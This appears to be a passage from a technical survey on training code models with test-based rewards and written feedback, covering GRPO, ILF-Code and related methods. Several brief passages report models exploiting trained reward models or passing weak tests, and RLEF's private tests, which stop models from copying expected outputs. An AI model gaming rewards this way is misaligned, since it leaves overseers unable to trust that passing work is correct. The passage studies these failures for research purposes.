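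The methods also differ in where the samples come from. Filtered imitation and DPO typically use samples drawn once, before training, while reinforcement learning usually draws new ones from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two approaches by running filtered imitation both ways on mathematics problems. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh samples was clearly ahead later, probably because the old samples resemble the current model's output less as training continues.

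For code, the evidence comes from *RLTF* (reinforcement learning from unit test feedback), a system from Tencent (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Switching from old samples to fresh ones raised pass@1 from 1.29% to 1.37% on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, half of them for testing. Fresh samples helped, as in mathematics, but the scores are so low that it's hard to say how much the choice matters for a strong model.

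### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Le and colleagues didn't use their four grades as weights directly, because doing so makes training unstable. Instead, they compared each sampled program with a baseline, the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. If W is the sampled program, W_b the baseline and r the grade, the model moves in the direction

$$\left(r(W) - r(W_b)\right) \sum_t \hat{q}(w_t)\, \nabla \log p(w_t)$$

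where the last term is the direction that makes token w_t more probable. Say the baseline crashes (-0.6) and the sample is the faulty three-line function (-0.3). The difference is +0.3, so training makes the faulty function more probable. Le and colleagues intended this, since the model then learns from an imperfect program if it is better than what the model would normally write.

The factor q̂ comes from a critic, a smaller model trained to predict which of the four outcomes a program will have. This factor gives more weight to tokens where the critic assigns a higher probability to the actual outcome. With both the critic and the baseline, the method reached a pass@1 of 2.20% on APPS, compared with 1.62% without the critic and 1.36% without the baseline.

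However, the model had already scored 2.00% before this training, so the gain was 0.2 points, or about ten of the 5,000 test problems. Further training to imitate the reference solutions lowered the score to 1.50%, probably because the model was overfitting. Training it to also imitate its own samples, without checking whether they were correct, gave 1.76%. The paper's headline figure of 2.69% includes a separate procedure that revises programs when the model is in use, using the example tests in the problem description.

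*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced PPOCoder, which keeps the same four grades and adds two comparisons with the reference solution. One counts matching pieces of the syntax tree, and the other counts matching data flows, meaning which variables get their values from which others. These comparisons were meant to give the model more to learn from than a single grade at the end. But as with BLEU, a correct program scores low on them if its structure differs from the reference solution's.

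PPOCoder trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. PPO normally needs a second trained model, the value model, to predict the reward from a partly written program. PPOCoder also subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the model diverges from its starting version.

RLTF goes further by using error messages to decide which code to penalize. If a program crashes on a misspelled name, Python reports the line, and Liu and colleagues penalize only that line. If the program times out, they penalize all of it, since no single line is clearly the cause. They also add a reward of -0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed, which gives the faulty three-line function 0.675 on our suite.

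On APPS, supervised training alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30%. Adding the CodeRL-style grades raised it to 1.37%, the line penalties to 1.41%, and the reward for the share of tests passed to 1.45%. On MBPP, without training on that dataset, RLTF scored 30.4%, against 26.1% for PPOCoder and 25.7% for CodeRL. Liu and colleagues note that their method reduced crashes and syntax errors more than errors of logic. This is to be expected because a failed assertion, unlike the error message from a crash, doesn't point to a line in the generated code.

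In all three systems, the model almost never solved an APPS problem at the first attempt, so nearly all the samples were failures. This is probably why the researchers put so much effort into telling one failure from another.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a much simpler reward, used to train a much stronger model. For contest problems, the verifier bases one reward on running the program against a prepared test suite. A second reward checks that the model puts its reasoning between the required tags, and the two are weighted equally. The team avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. The code data consisted of 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub.

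The contest sites don't publish their tests, so the team had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. The team then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed incorrect submissions. This goes further than the admission check described earlier because it tries the tests on several wrong programs.

DeepSeek-R1 also shows that imitation and reinforcement learning can be combined. The team first trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples, then used reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and used them for another round of imitation. That dataset had about 800,000 examples, of which 211,129 were code. A final round of reinforcement learning followed. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, pass@1 was 57.5% after the first stage, then 63.5%, 64.6%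 and 65.9% after the next three.

The report acknowledges that testing software projects took so long that the team did little reinforcement learning on them. SWE-RL, a system described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), avoids slow tests by comparing the model's patch with the reference patch instead. It solved 41.0% of the tasks in the human-verified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. By 2026, KAT-Coder-V2.5 and LEGO-RL were running the projects' own tests during training, using the sandboxes described in the previous section.

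*ExecVerify*, published in July 2026, extends rule-based rewards to questions about how programs run. It first trains a model to predict which statement a program will execute next, and what value or type a variable will have. For example, the model might be asked for the value of `lst` after the faulty function has sorted [5, -1, 7, 0, 6]. The verifier gets the right answer by running the code, so the answer is reliable even when the program is faulty. A second stage trains the model to write programs. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters matched models with 32 billion at reasoning about code execution, and its pass@1 on code generation was up to 5.9% better than that of strong baselines.

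### A GRPO calculation with eight samples

*DeepSeek-R1* used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced a year earlier. GRPO doesn't need PPO's value model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this saves memory, but GRPO usually needs many more samples per task because it compares each one only with the others. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 samples per question and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

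Take a group of G samples, and let r̄ be the mean of their rewards and s the standard deviation. A sample with reward r_i then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes a sample with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. Let ρ be the sample's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

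$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, \text{KL}$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 - ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change a sample's probability much further in one update. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the three-lowest-numbers task, and two pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The raw advantage is 1 - 0.25 = +0.75 for each pass and 0 - 0.25 = -0.25 for each failure. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, and dividing by it gives about +1.73 and -0.58. Some versions skip this division. For example, *Ockhamareto* (2026), by Huang, Harman and colleagues, describes a simplified GRPO that uses the raw difference. It trains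 a model to write tests, using groups of eight.

The push depends on how many samples pass:

| Passing samples out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When few programs pass, training strongly reinforces those that do, which is useful if they are correct. But suppose the suite contains only the published example, and one of the two passing programs is the faulty three-line function. Both programs get a reward of 1. The formula uses only the rewards, so both also get an advantage of +1.73, and training makes both more probable.

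If the suite included the assertion about -1 and 0, only the correct program would pass. It would get +2.65, and the faulty function would get -0.38. Leaving out the test therefore turns a small push against the wrong program into a large push in its favor, and weakens the push for the right one. An overly strict test instead penalizes correct code. If it rejects a correct program while two others pass, the correct program gets -0.58. A later section covers experiments on how much such errors hurt a model over a whole training run.

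Dividing by the standard deviation can also make partial credit count as much as full credit. Suppose seven programs crash and score 0, while the faulty function scores 0.75 for the share of tests it passes. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as a fully correct program would get in its place, because the division removes the difference in scale. A program that scores 0.2 for printing "0" would also get +2.65 if the other seven scored 0. Without the division, that program would get +0.175 and a fully correct one +0.875. A trainer who wants to give partial credit has a good reason to skip the division.

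Once all eight samples have the right format, the format reward raises every score by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it from the advantages. The format reward therefore affects training only while some samples still get the format wrong.

In standard GRPO, every token in a program gets the same advantage. The faulty function's first line is fine and its sorting step could be part of a correct solution, but when the program fails, training discourages those lines as much as the omission of the condition. Over many samples, this should partly even out, because the same good lines also appear in programs that pass.

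### When all eight fail

If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so software typically adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards then don't change the model at all, although the computer has written and tested eight programs. The same happens when all eight pass, but in that case the model has less left to learn.

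This is common on hard tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task, all the samples in a group of eight fail 92% of the time, and all those in a group of 64 fail 53% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) points out that such groups also make training noisier, because fewer tasks in each batch contribute anything. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, is to draw extra tasks and drop those on which the samples all pass or all fail, until the batch is full. *DAPO* reached the same performance in fewer training steps this way. More recent work still addresses this problem, including *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which builds on dynamic sampling.

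Fewer training steps don't necessarily mean less computing, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, because the count leaves out the discarded samples. Suppose a trainer keeps sampling programs for one task until there is at least one pass and one failure. If p is the chance that a sample passes, the expected number of samples is

$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The 1 counts the first sample. The second term covers the case in which that sample passes, which has probability p, and the trainer needs another 1/(1 - p) samples on average to get a failure. The third term covers the case in which the first sample fails and the trainer needs a pass. The expected total is 3 samples at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Dynamic sampling therefore steers training toward tasks the model can already solve some of the time.

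Filtered imitation and training on pairs have the same problem. If no program passes, there is nothing to imitate and no passing program to put into a pair. Partial credit gives failing programs different scores, but it may push the model toward the faulty function or toward printing "0".

A more informative verdict could help. Guan and colleagues rank types of verdict by how much information they carry, from yes/no through scores and rankings up to text. All the methods above reduce the verdict to a number, a yes/no decision or, at most, the position of an error. A person who reads the faulty function can write "leave out every number that isn't above zero", which is enough to repair it even if all eight samples failed. ILF-Code trains on repairs made from this kind of written feedback.

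## How ILF-Code learns from written feedback on failed programs

In ILF-Code, a person explains what is wrong with a failed program, and a second model, the refinement model, uses the explanation to repair it. If the repaired program, which Chen and colleagues call a refinement, passes the tests, the original model trains on it.

One round of the algorithm goes like this:

1. Sample programs from the original model for each task.
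2. Run the tests and keep the programs that fail.
3. Have people write what is wrong with each failed program and how to fix it.
4. Give the refinement model the task, the failed program and the feedback, and have it write repaired versions.
5. Run the tests again and keep the repaired versions that pass.
6. Fine-tune the original model (train it further on a small dataset) to write the repaired program when it sees the task.

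The training examples in step 6 contain only the task and the repaired program, without the failed program or the feedback. The model therefore learns to write the better program at the first attempt rather than to respond to criticism, and its later users don't have to supply feedback. Earlier work, including that of Austin and colleagues, had shown that models write better code when a person comments on their attempts, but those models needed the comments while in use.

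ILF-Code uses the tests as a filter twice. In step 2, people see only the programs that fail, so a wrong program that passes never gets feedback. In step 5, the model learns only from repairs that pass, and the algorithm doesn't require anyone to read them first.

A trainer can repeat the round with the fine-tuned model, though Chen and colleagues ran only one round in their code experiment. Each new round needs new feedback, because a written comment about one faulty program applies only to that program. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post introducing the method, describes this as a disadvantage compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model trained on the comparisons can score any number of new outputs.

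### One repair from start to finish

Chen and colleagues use the three-lowest-numbers task to show the refinement model's input and output. The original model generated the faulty three-line function. With the four assertions from earlier as the test suite, the function fails because it returns 4 for [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7], so step 2 keeps it.

The printed feedback points out that the code sums the three smallest numbers rather than the three smallest positive ones, then gives the remedy: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." This identifies the condition that the program ignores, whereas a failed assertion would only have shown that 4 is the wrong answer for one list.

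The refinement model receives the task description with its example, the faulty code and the feedback, under separate headings. After a last heading for the refinement, it should write the function out again with one new line before the sorting step:

```
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

The new line keeps only numbers above zero. On [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] the function now adds 5, 6 and 7 and returns 18. It passes the other three assertions too, so step 5 keeps it.

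In step 6, the input is the task description with its one example, [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7], and the target is the four-line function. Neither contains -1 or the annotator's comment. Training makes the model more likely to write a line that removes non-positive numbers when the description contains the words "lowest positive numbers". Training on many such pairs is also meant to help it handle similar conditions correctly in tasks it hasn't seen.

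### From a target distribution to supervised learning

Chen and colleagues also give the method a mathematical justification. It starts from an ideal distribution over programs, in which better programs are more probable. For a task t, the target probability of a program x₁ is

$$\pi^*_t(x_1) \propto \exp\left(\beta R(x_1, t)\right)$$

R is the reward, and β sets how strongly the target favors a high reward. For code, R is EVAL, so a passing program gets weight exp(β) and a failing one gets exp(0) = 1. Suppose there are three candidate programs and one passes. With β = 2, the weights are 7.39, 1 and 1, which gives the passing program a probability of 79%. With β = 5, its probability is 99%. Real tasks have far more failing programs than passing ones, so β has to be very large before the passing ones get most of the probability.

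Training should bring the model's own distribution, π_θ, close to this target. Chen and colleagues measure the distance with the KL divergence, averaged over tasks:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi^*_t,\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t)\right)\right]$$

For one task, the divergence is the sum over all programs of π\*·log π\* minus the sum of π\*·log π_θ. Training can't change the first sum, because it doesn't involve the model. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as minimizing

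$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{x_1} \pi^*_t(x_1) \log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid t)\right]$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a model to copy examples, except that each program counts in proportion to its target probability.

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible program. Sampling from the target doesn't work either, because it requires correct programs, which the model fails to produce. Chen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw programs from another distribution, the proposal distribution q, and weight each program by π\*/q to correct for the difference.

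The proposal distribution describes steps 1 to 5 as a formula:

$$q_t(x_1) \propto \sum_{x_0, f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid t)\ \mathbf{1}[\text{EVAL}(x_0,t)=0]\ \, p_F(f \mid t, x_0)\ \, \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)\ \, \mathbf{1}[\text{EVAL}(x_1,t)=1]$$

From left to right, the factors are:

- the chance that the original model writes the program x₀
- the first filter, which is 1 if x₀ fails the tests and 0 if it passes
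- the chance that a person responds to x₀ with the feedback f
- the chance that a reviser who follows this feedback turns x₀ into x₁
- the second filter, which is 1 if x₁ passes and 0 if it fails

The sum is over all failed programs and all feedback that could lead to x₁. In practice, annotators supply the feedback and the refinement model uses it to revise the programs.

The i-th sampled refinement should then get the weight

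$$w_i = \frac{\pi^*_t(x_1^i)}{q_t(x_1^i)}$$

The numerator is easy to compute, apart from a constant. The denominator isn't, since it depends on how likely people are to write each possible comment. Chen and colleagues get around this by assuming that q is roughly the same for all sampled refinements, which they attribute to the high quality of human feedback. The weights then depend only on the reward, and dividing by their total makes them add up to 1:

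$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R(x_1^i, t))}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R(x_1^j, t))}$$

As β grows, nearly all the weight moves to the refinement with the highest reward, x₁\*. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) \approx -\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid t)\right]$$

which is supervised learning on the best refinement for each task.

For code, the last step can't identify a best refinement, because every refinement that passes the second filter has a reward of exactly 1. All of them therefore get the same weight, whatever β is. If five pass, each gets a weight of 1/5. In the experiment, Chen and colleagues picked one passing refinement per task at random. Choosing a best refinement makes more sense in their work on text summaries, where they had a language model score each refinement.

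The assumption that q is constant is hard to defend. Good feedback can make most refinements correct, but it doesn't make them equally probable. Given the feedback above, a refinement model will probably add the one-line filter far more often than it writes a loop that picks out the smallest positive number three times. Both programs pass, so the target gives them equal probability, and the exact weights would count the loop more heavily to make up for its rarity. Without those weights, the model learns the filtered proposal distribution rather than the target in the derivation, though this may do no harm in practice.

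Chen and colleagues also contrast their objective with reinforcement learning, which trains a model toward whatever behavior earns the most reward. They argue that ILF produces a dataset of good outputs and so teaches a model to write diverse ones. This is possible if the dataset has many refinements per task, but the code experiment used only one, so the model saw little variety in how to solve any particular problem.

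### What the guarantee covers

According to Chen and colleagues, the proposal distribution "is guaranteed to place higher probability mass on higher-quality programs" than the original model does. They measure quality by the unit test pass rate. Their one-line proof is that the second filter is zero for every failing program, so only passing programs are left.

The feedback plays no part in this proof. A trainer could make random edits to failed programs, keep the few that passed, and have the same guarantee. The feedback should make passing repairs common enough to collect, but only an experiment can show whether it does. The guarantee also applies to the training data rather than to the fine-tuned model, which might learn little from the data or learn the wrong thing.

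Since "higher-quality" means only that a program passes, the guarantee also holds for a dataset with wrong programs in it. An exercise page on a tutorial site, w3resource's *Python*, has the same task with the same function name, and runs its solution on three lists:

- [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7], with the answer 37
- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], with the answer 6
- [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5], with the answer 6

Suppose a trainer uses these as the test suite. The faulty function returns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 on the last list and fails, so it goes to an annotator, who writes the feedback about negatives and zero. Now suppose the refinement model acts on only half of this and adds a line that removes zeros:

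```
    lst = [x for x in lst if x != 0]
```

This repair passes all three tests because none of their lists contains a negative number. On [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] it returns -1 + 5 + 6 = 10 instead of 18. The feedback mentioned negatives, but step 5 only runs the tests and doesn't compare the repair with the feedback. Chen and colleagues note that a passing refinement may not have used the feedback at all.

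Suppose the refinement model writes the correct repair 30% of the time, the zeros-only repair 10% of the time, and a program that fails the rest of the time. After the second filter, a quarter of the surviving programs are wrong. If the trainer picks one at random, there is a one-in-four chance that the only answer the model sees for this task is wrong, and training treats it as correct.

Errors at the first filter affect which programs get feedback. An incorrect program that passes gets none, and when a correct program fails, the annotator has to explain how to fix code that isn't broken.

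One of the feedback examples that Chen and colleagues print looks like such a case. The task is to count the lists in a given tuple (a fixed sequence that Python writes in parentheses). The model's program counts each item in the tuple that is a list, as the description asks. The annotator reports that it works for several lists but not for a single one. This is probably because Python reads `([1, 2, 3])` as just a list; a tuple with one item needs a comma, as in `([1, 2, 3],)`. The failed test presumably passed a bare list and expected the answer 1. The annotator suggests checking whether the input is a list and, if so, wrapping it in another list. A refinement model that follows this advice writes code that handles a badly formed test, and the original model then learns to do the same.

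The post introducing ILF argues that its training is process-based, because feedback guides what the model learns at each training step. It says such methods should be less prone to reward hacking than methods that judge only the final result. This argument has some merit, since ILF doesn't push the model toward whatever earns the highest score. But in the code version, the feedback only influences which repairs the refinement model writes. A repair must then pass the tests to enter the training data, and the tests judge only the final result.

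### Collecting the feedback

Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, an openly available code model with 6.1 billion parameters, as both the original model and the refinement model. They fine-tuned two copies, one to make the refinement model and one to make the final model. Each training example for the refinement model had a task, a failed program and human feedback as input, and a human-written repair as the target. The final model learned only from tasks and refinements.

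The algorithm doesn't require a specially trained refinement model. A larger model may be able to follow feedback with just a few examples in its prompt, in which case no one has to write repairs to train it. Chen and colleagues trained their own mainly because they had limited money and computing power.

ILF-Code divides the MBPP tasks by number. It leaves out the first ten and uses tasks 11 to 110 for the final evaluation, tasks 111 to 310 for training the refinement model, and tasks 311 to 974 for producing the refinements. Keeping the last two groups separate matters because the refinement model could otherwise repeat human repairs memorized from its training tasks.

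CodeGen-Mono wrote 30 programs for each task. In the two training groups, the researchers used only tasks on which all 30 failed. This is stricter than the algorithm requires, since step 2 would also accept a failed program on a task that the model sometimes solves. It directs the feedback to tasks where ordinary filtering would find nothing. It also means that a single false positive among the 30 programs removes a task from the experiment. The number of tasks shrank at each stage:

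| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All of MBPP | 974 |
| All 30 programs failed | 321 |
| Usable feedback and human repair | 195 |
| Of these, used to train the refinement model | 44 |
| Of these, given to the refinement model to repair | 128 |
| At least one of 30 refinements passed | 78 |

The 44 and the 128 add up to 172, and the remaining 23 presumably belong to the evaluation tasks, since the researchers collected feedback for every group.

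The annotators came from Surge AI, a data-labeling company. For each task they saw up to ten failed programs, the unit tests, and the test that each program had failed. They first chose a program that looked relatively easy to correct, or skipped the task if every program needed extensive changes. Then they wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it. Finally, they copied the program and made the smallest changes that would let it pass the tests.

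The annotators' instructions include good and bad examples of feedback on a program that returns the smallest items in a list when the task asks for the largest. The good example points out this mistake and names a Python function that finds the largest items. One bad example gives the fix without explaining the mistake, and another writes out the replacement line. Annotators could name variables and functions but couldn't write whole lines of code, because the refinement model would then only have to copy the repair from the feedback.

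The annotators saw all three tests, while the original model sees only one. The extra tests made bugs easier to find, but they also let annotators write feedback that fits the hidden tests rather than the description, as in the task about counting lists. The final evaluation uses different tasks, so the feedback doesn't give away its answers.

The researchers kept an annotation if the human repair passed all the tests, if they read the feedback and judged it correct, and if the repair met the edit-distance rule, which caps the changes at half the length of the longer program. The faulty three-line function has 72 characters and its repair has 108, counting spaces and line breaks. The repair only adds one line of 36 characters, so the edit distance is 36, under the limit of 54. A correct program written from scratch could easily exceed the limit. The rule is probably meant to teach the refinement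 model to repair a program instead of replacing it.

These choices favor programs that are nearly right. Annotators picked the easiest to correct of up to ten failures, and about two fifths of the 321 tasks were dropped before the refinement model was used. The 195 kept examples therefore come from tasks on which the model had failed 30 times but had come close at least once. We can't tell from them how well feedback works when none of a model's attempts are close to correct.

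Each annotated sample cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average. The fastest tenth took four minutes or less, and the slowest tenth took 43 minutes or more. ILF depends on feedback being less work to write than repairs. Chen and colleagues state this as an assumption, and their figures can't be used to test it because the same people did both tasks and the averages cover both together. For the three-lowest-numbers task, an experienced programmer could probably add the missing line as quickly as describe it. Writing feedback instead should save more work on long programs, where a repair can require reading documentation and testing several changes.

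Chen and colleagues count 122 pieces of feedback, 44 for training the refinement model and 78 for the refinements that passed. But a trainer can't know in advance which refinements will pass, so people had to write feedback for all 128 tasks in the second group. That makes 172 pieces, or about $4,000 at the average price. This somewhat overstates the cost of ILF itself, because it includes human repairs for those 128 tasks, which the researchers collected only for comparison. But it leaves out whatever they paid for annotations they later rejected.

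### Why a survey calls the method partly rule-based

Guan and colleagues don't explain in their survey why they label ILF-Code partly rule-based. The edit-distance rule is the most likely reason, since they recommend rule-based verifiers for constraints such as format and length. But Chen and colleagues applied this rule only to repairs written by people, when preparing the refinement model's training data, and never to programs written by a model.

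The label "rule-based" could also refer to the tests themselves. Guan and colleagues call a verifier in mathematics rule-based when it compares a solution's result with a known answer, and an assert statement similarly compares a function's return value with an expected one. But the survey uses the term inconsistently. Its text describes two mathematics methods, STaR and RFT, as using rule-based verifiers, while its table puts them in a separate category, "Golden Annotation".

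## What the ILF-Code experiment showed and what followed it

In early 2023, Chen and colleagues tested ILF-Code on CodeGen-Mono. After training on 78 refinements, the model solved 36% of the test tasks with a single sample, up from 26%. Code models have since improved so much that these scores are out of date, but the experiment's comparisons are still useful because they help separate the effect of the feedback from that of extra training.

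### Pass rates after training on 78 repairs

Each version of the model wrote 30 programs for each of the 100 test tasks.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
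| ILF-Code's refinements | 36% | 68% |

InstructGPT here means text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. It wrote both the feedback and the repairs for its two rows.

The strangest result, in the second row, is that training on correct, human-written solutions lowered pass@1 by four points. This drop matters because the paper's headline comparison changed between versions. The first version's abstract reports a relative gain of 38%, which is the 10-point rise from 26% to 36% divided by 26. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues report an improvement "from 22% to 36%", measured against the model trained on MBPP's solutions. They also changed the results table's label for those solutions from "gold standard" to baseline.

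There is a case for the new baseline, since a trainer who has the tasks and their solutions would normally just train on the solutions. But the model started at 26%, so ILF-Code added 10 points. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think it started at 22% and gained 14.

Training on MBPP's correct solutions made the model worse, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because those solutions are too unlike the code the model writes itself. They measured the perplexity of each training program, which is how poorly the original model predicts its text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The three sources (MBPP's solutions, human repairs and refinements) had similar distributions, but more of the MBPP solutions had a perplexity of 100 or above. A repair keeps most of the model's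 own program, so training on it mostly changes the part that was wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to train one model on the least surprising MBPP solutions and another on the most surprising ones.

### What the feedback contributed

To check whether repairs depend on the feedback, Chen and colleagues gave the original CodeGen-Mono a failed program and a person's feedback on it, with one worked example in the prompt. Of its repairs, 2.0% passed (pass@1), and pass@10 was 13.8%. When they shuffled the feedback so that each program came with comments about a different one, pass@1 fell to 0.4% and pass@10 to 4.0%. The model was therefore using the content of the feedback, though not well.

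Fine-tuning on 44 human repairs turned this weak repairer into the refinement model, which had a pass@1 of 19% and a pass@10 of 47%. Chen and colleagues compare these rates with 0% for the original model, but they used only tasks that the original model had failed in all 30 samples. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all 30 samples 55% of the time, so the original model would probably have solved some of these tasks given a new set of samples. They ran the shuffling test only on the original model, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuned model depended on the feedback.

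The refinement model did worse when the feedback named more bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such feedback into steps and having the model fix one bug at a time.

In a sample of 50 pieces of feedback from people and 50 from InstructGPT, the human feedback addressed 1.8 bugs on average, against 1.1 for InstructGPT. Across the whole dataset, the human feedback was nearly three times as long. InstructGPT's feedback was that nothing needed fixing in 14% of cases, although every program had failed its tests, and it was unrelated to the program in another 8%. For one program that counted capital letters instead of letters in their alphabetical position, InstructGPT's entire feedback was "Great job!" Generating InstructGPT feedback for more tasks, up to 200, improved the trained model a little, but it never matched ILF-Code.

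The difference of 11 to 17 points can't be attributed to human feedback alone, because InstructGPT wrote the repairs as well as the alternative feedback. The final model never receives the feedback, so poor feedback can harm it only through the repairs, and InstructGPT's repairs had to pass the same tests as all the others. Chen and colleagues note that these repairs were often correct even when the feedback wasn't. Some other property of the repairs must have made them poor training examples. Perhaps they were less like CodeGen-Mono's own code.

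An appendix to the journal version helps here by keeping the human feedback and changing only the refinement model:

| Refinement model, given human feedback | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, fine-tuned for repairs | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples in its prompt | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-4, two examples in its prompt | 32% | 65% |

A trainer could thus skip the special refinement model and get about the same result. GPT-4 was by far the strongest programmer of the three, but its repairs did not make better training data. This may be because a model learns best from code close to its own, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results do not include GPT-4 using its own feedback, which would have shown whether human feedback was still needed.

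### How much 100 tasks can show

If a model either always or never solved each task, a pass rate of 36% on 100 tasks would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{100}} \approx 0.048$$

or nearly 5 points. The real error is somewhat smaller, because a task solved in some of the 30 samples counts as a fraction.

The same calculation gives a standard error of about 6.5 points for the gap between two models, so the 10-point gain over the original model is only about 1.5 standard errors. Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, since both faced the same tasks, but this can't be done from the published averages. The gain is probably real. The 3-point lead over training on human-written repairs could easily be noise, and pass@10 was identical, so the evidence that ILF-Code is better is weak. It is safer to conclude that the refinement model's repairs were about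 as useful as human ones.

Tuning probably didn't favor ILF-Code, because Chen and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each of the other methods but gave ILF-Code the settings that worked best for training on MBPP's solutions.

The larger limits are that they used one small model, one benchmark of beginners' tasks and one round of training. Their study of text summaries gives the method some support outside programming. As the feedback increased to 5,000 pieces, the summaries kept improving, and ILF did at least as well as training on human-written summaries.

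The first version of the paper also suggests that ILF's process-based signal reduces reward hacking, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### Error messages and model-written explanations

When a program fails, Python prints an error message. Two months after ILF-Code, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) used these messages in place of human feedback in *LETI*. They trained two smaller CodeGen-Mono models, with 350 million and 2 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote 128 programs per MBPP training task, and the interpreter ran them.

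Each training example starts with a "good" or "bad" marker, followed by the error message if there was one, then the task and the program. The model also trains on failed programs, without a repair step, but learns to associate them with the "bad" marker and a particular error. Users then put the "good" marker in the prompt to ask for a program that passes.

The larger model's pass@1 on MBPP rose from 4.5% to 28.0% after training, but most of the original model's failures were syntax errors caused by stray text around the program. When a simple rule cut this text off, the original model scored 26.9% and the trained model 29.5%. Errors from undefined names fell from 810 to 94 in 8,000 programs, while failed assertions rose from 3,835 to 4,376. Wang and colleagues point out that an assertion error gives the model little information about what to fix.

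Even so, the 2-billion-parameter model improved 2.2 times as fast per round with the messages as with the good and bad markers alone, and the smaller model improved 1.6 times as fast. But on the 164 tasks from the Codex paper, the larger model's pass@1 fell from 23.7% to 21.6% with the messages and to 19.9% without them.

A stronger model can turn an error message into an explanation. In *LEDEX* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues criticized ILF's human annotation as unscalable and used GPT-3.5 instead. Given a task, a failed program and the error message or failed test, GPT-3.5 explained the bug and wrote a repair. As in ILF-Code, they kept only repairs that passed the tests, which left 13,735 explanations with repairs. At ILF-Code's average price per annotation, which included a human repair, that many would have cost about $316,000.

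Jiang and colleagues train the model itself to write both the explanation and the repair, so it can debug its own programs when it is used. They tested CodeLlama-7B on MBPP and the Codex tasks, allowing one repair after each failed program. Without training, its pass@1 after the repair was 42.6%. Training raised this to 56.8% with data from GPT-3.5, 53.2% with data from the larger CodeLlama-34B, and 50.3% with filtered data the model had generated itself. Stronger teachers helped more, but the model's own data gave more than half the gain that GPT-3.5's data did.

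These figures aren't comparable with ILF-Code's, because the model sees a test failure before it tries again. Its first attempts on MBPP also improved, from 38.2% to 48.9%. The training data included correct first attempts as well as repairs, so either could have caused this improvement.

The weak point in Jiang and colleagues' work is that they count an explanation as correct if the repair that follows it passes. Chen and colleagues had found that InstructGPT often wrote a correct repair after wrong feedback. Developers also rated explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-3.5's averaged 3.2. StarCoder's became more useful but were still mediocre, with their rating rising from 1.7 to 2.6 after fine-tuning and to 2.8 after reinforcement learning that also rewarded good explanations.

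### Feedback inside reinforcement learning

ILF-Code aims to make feedback unnecessary, whereas *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to use feedback. The model gets up to three attempts at a contest problem. After each failure, it sees the results of a few public tests. The final program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests, including private ones, and -1 otherwise. The private tests prevent the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

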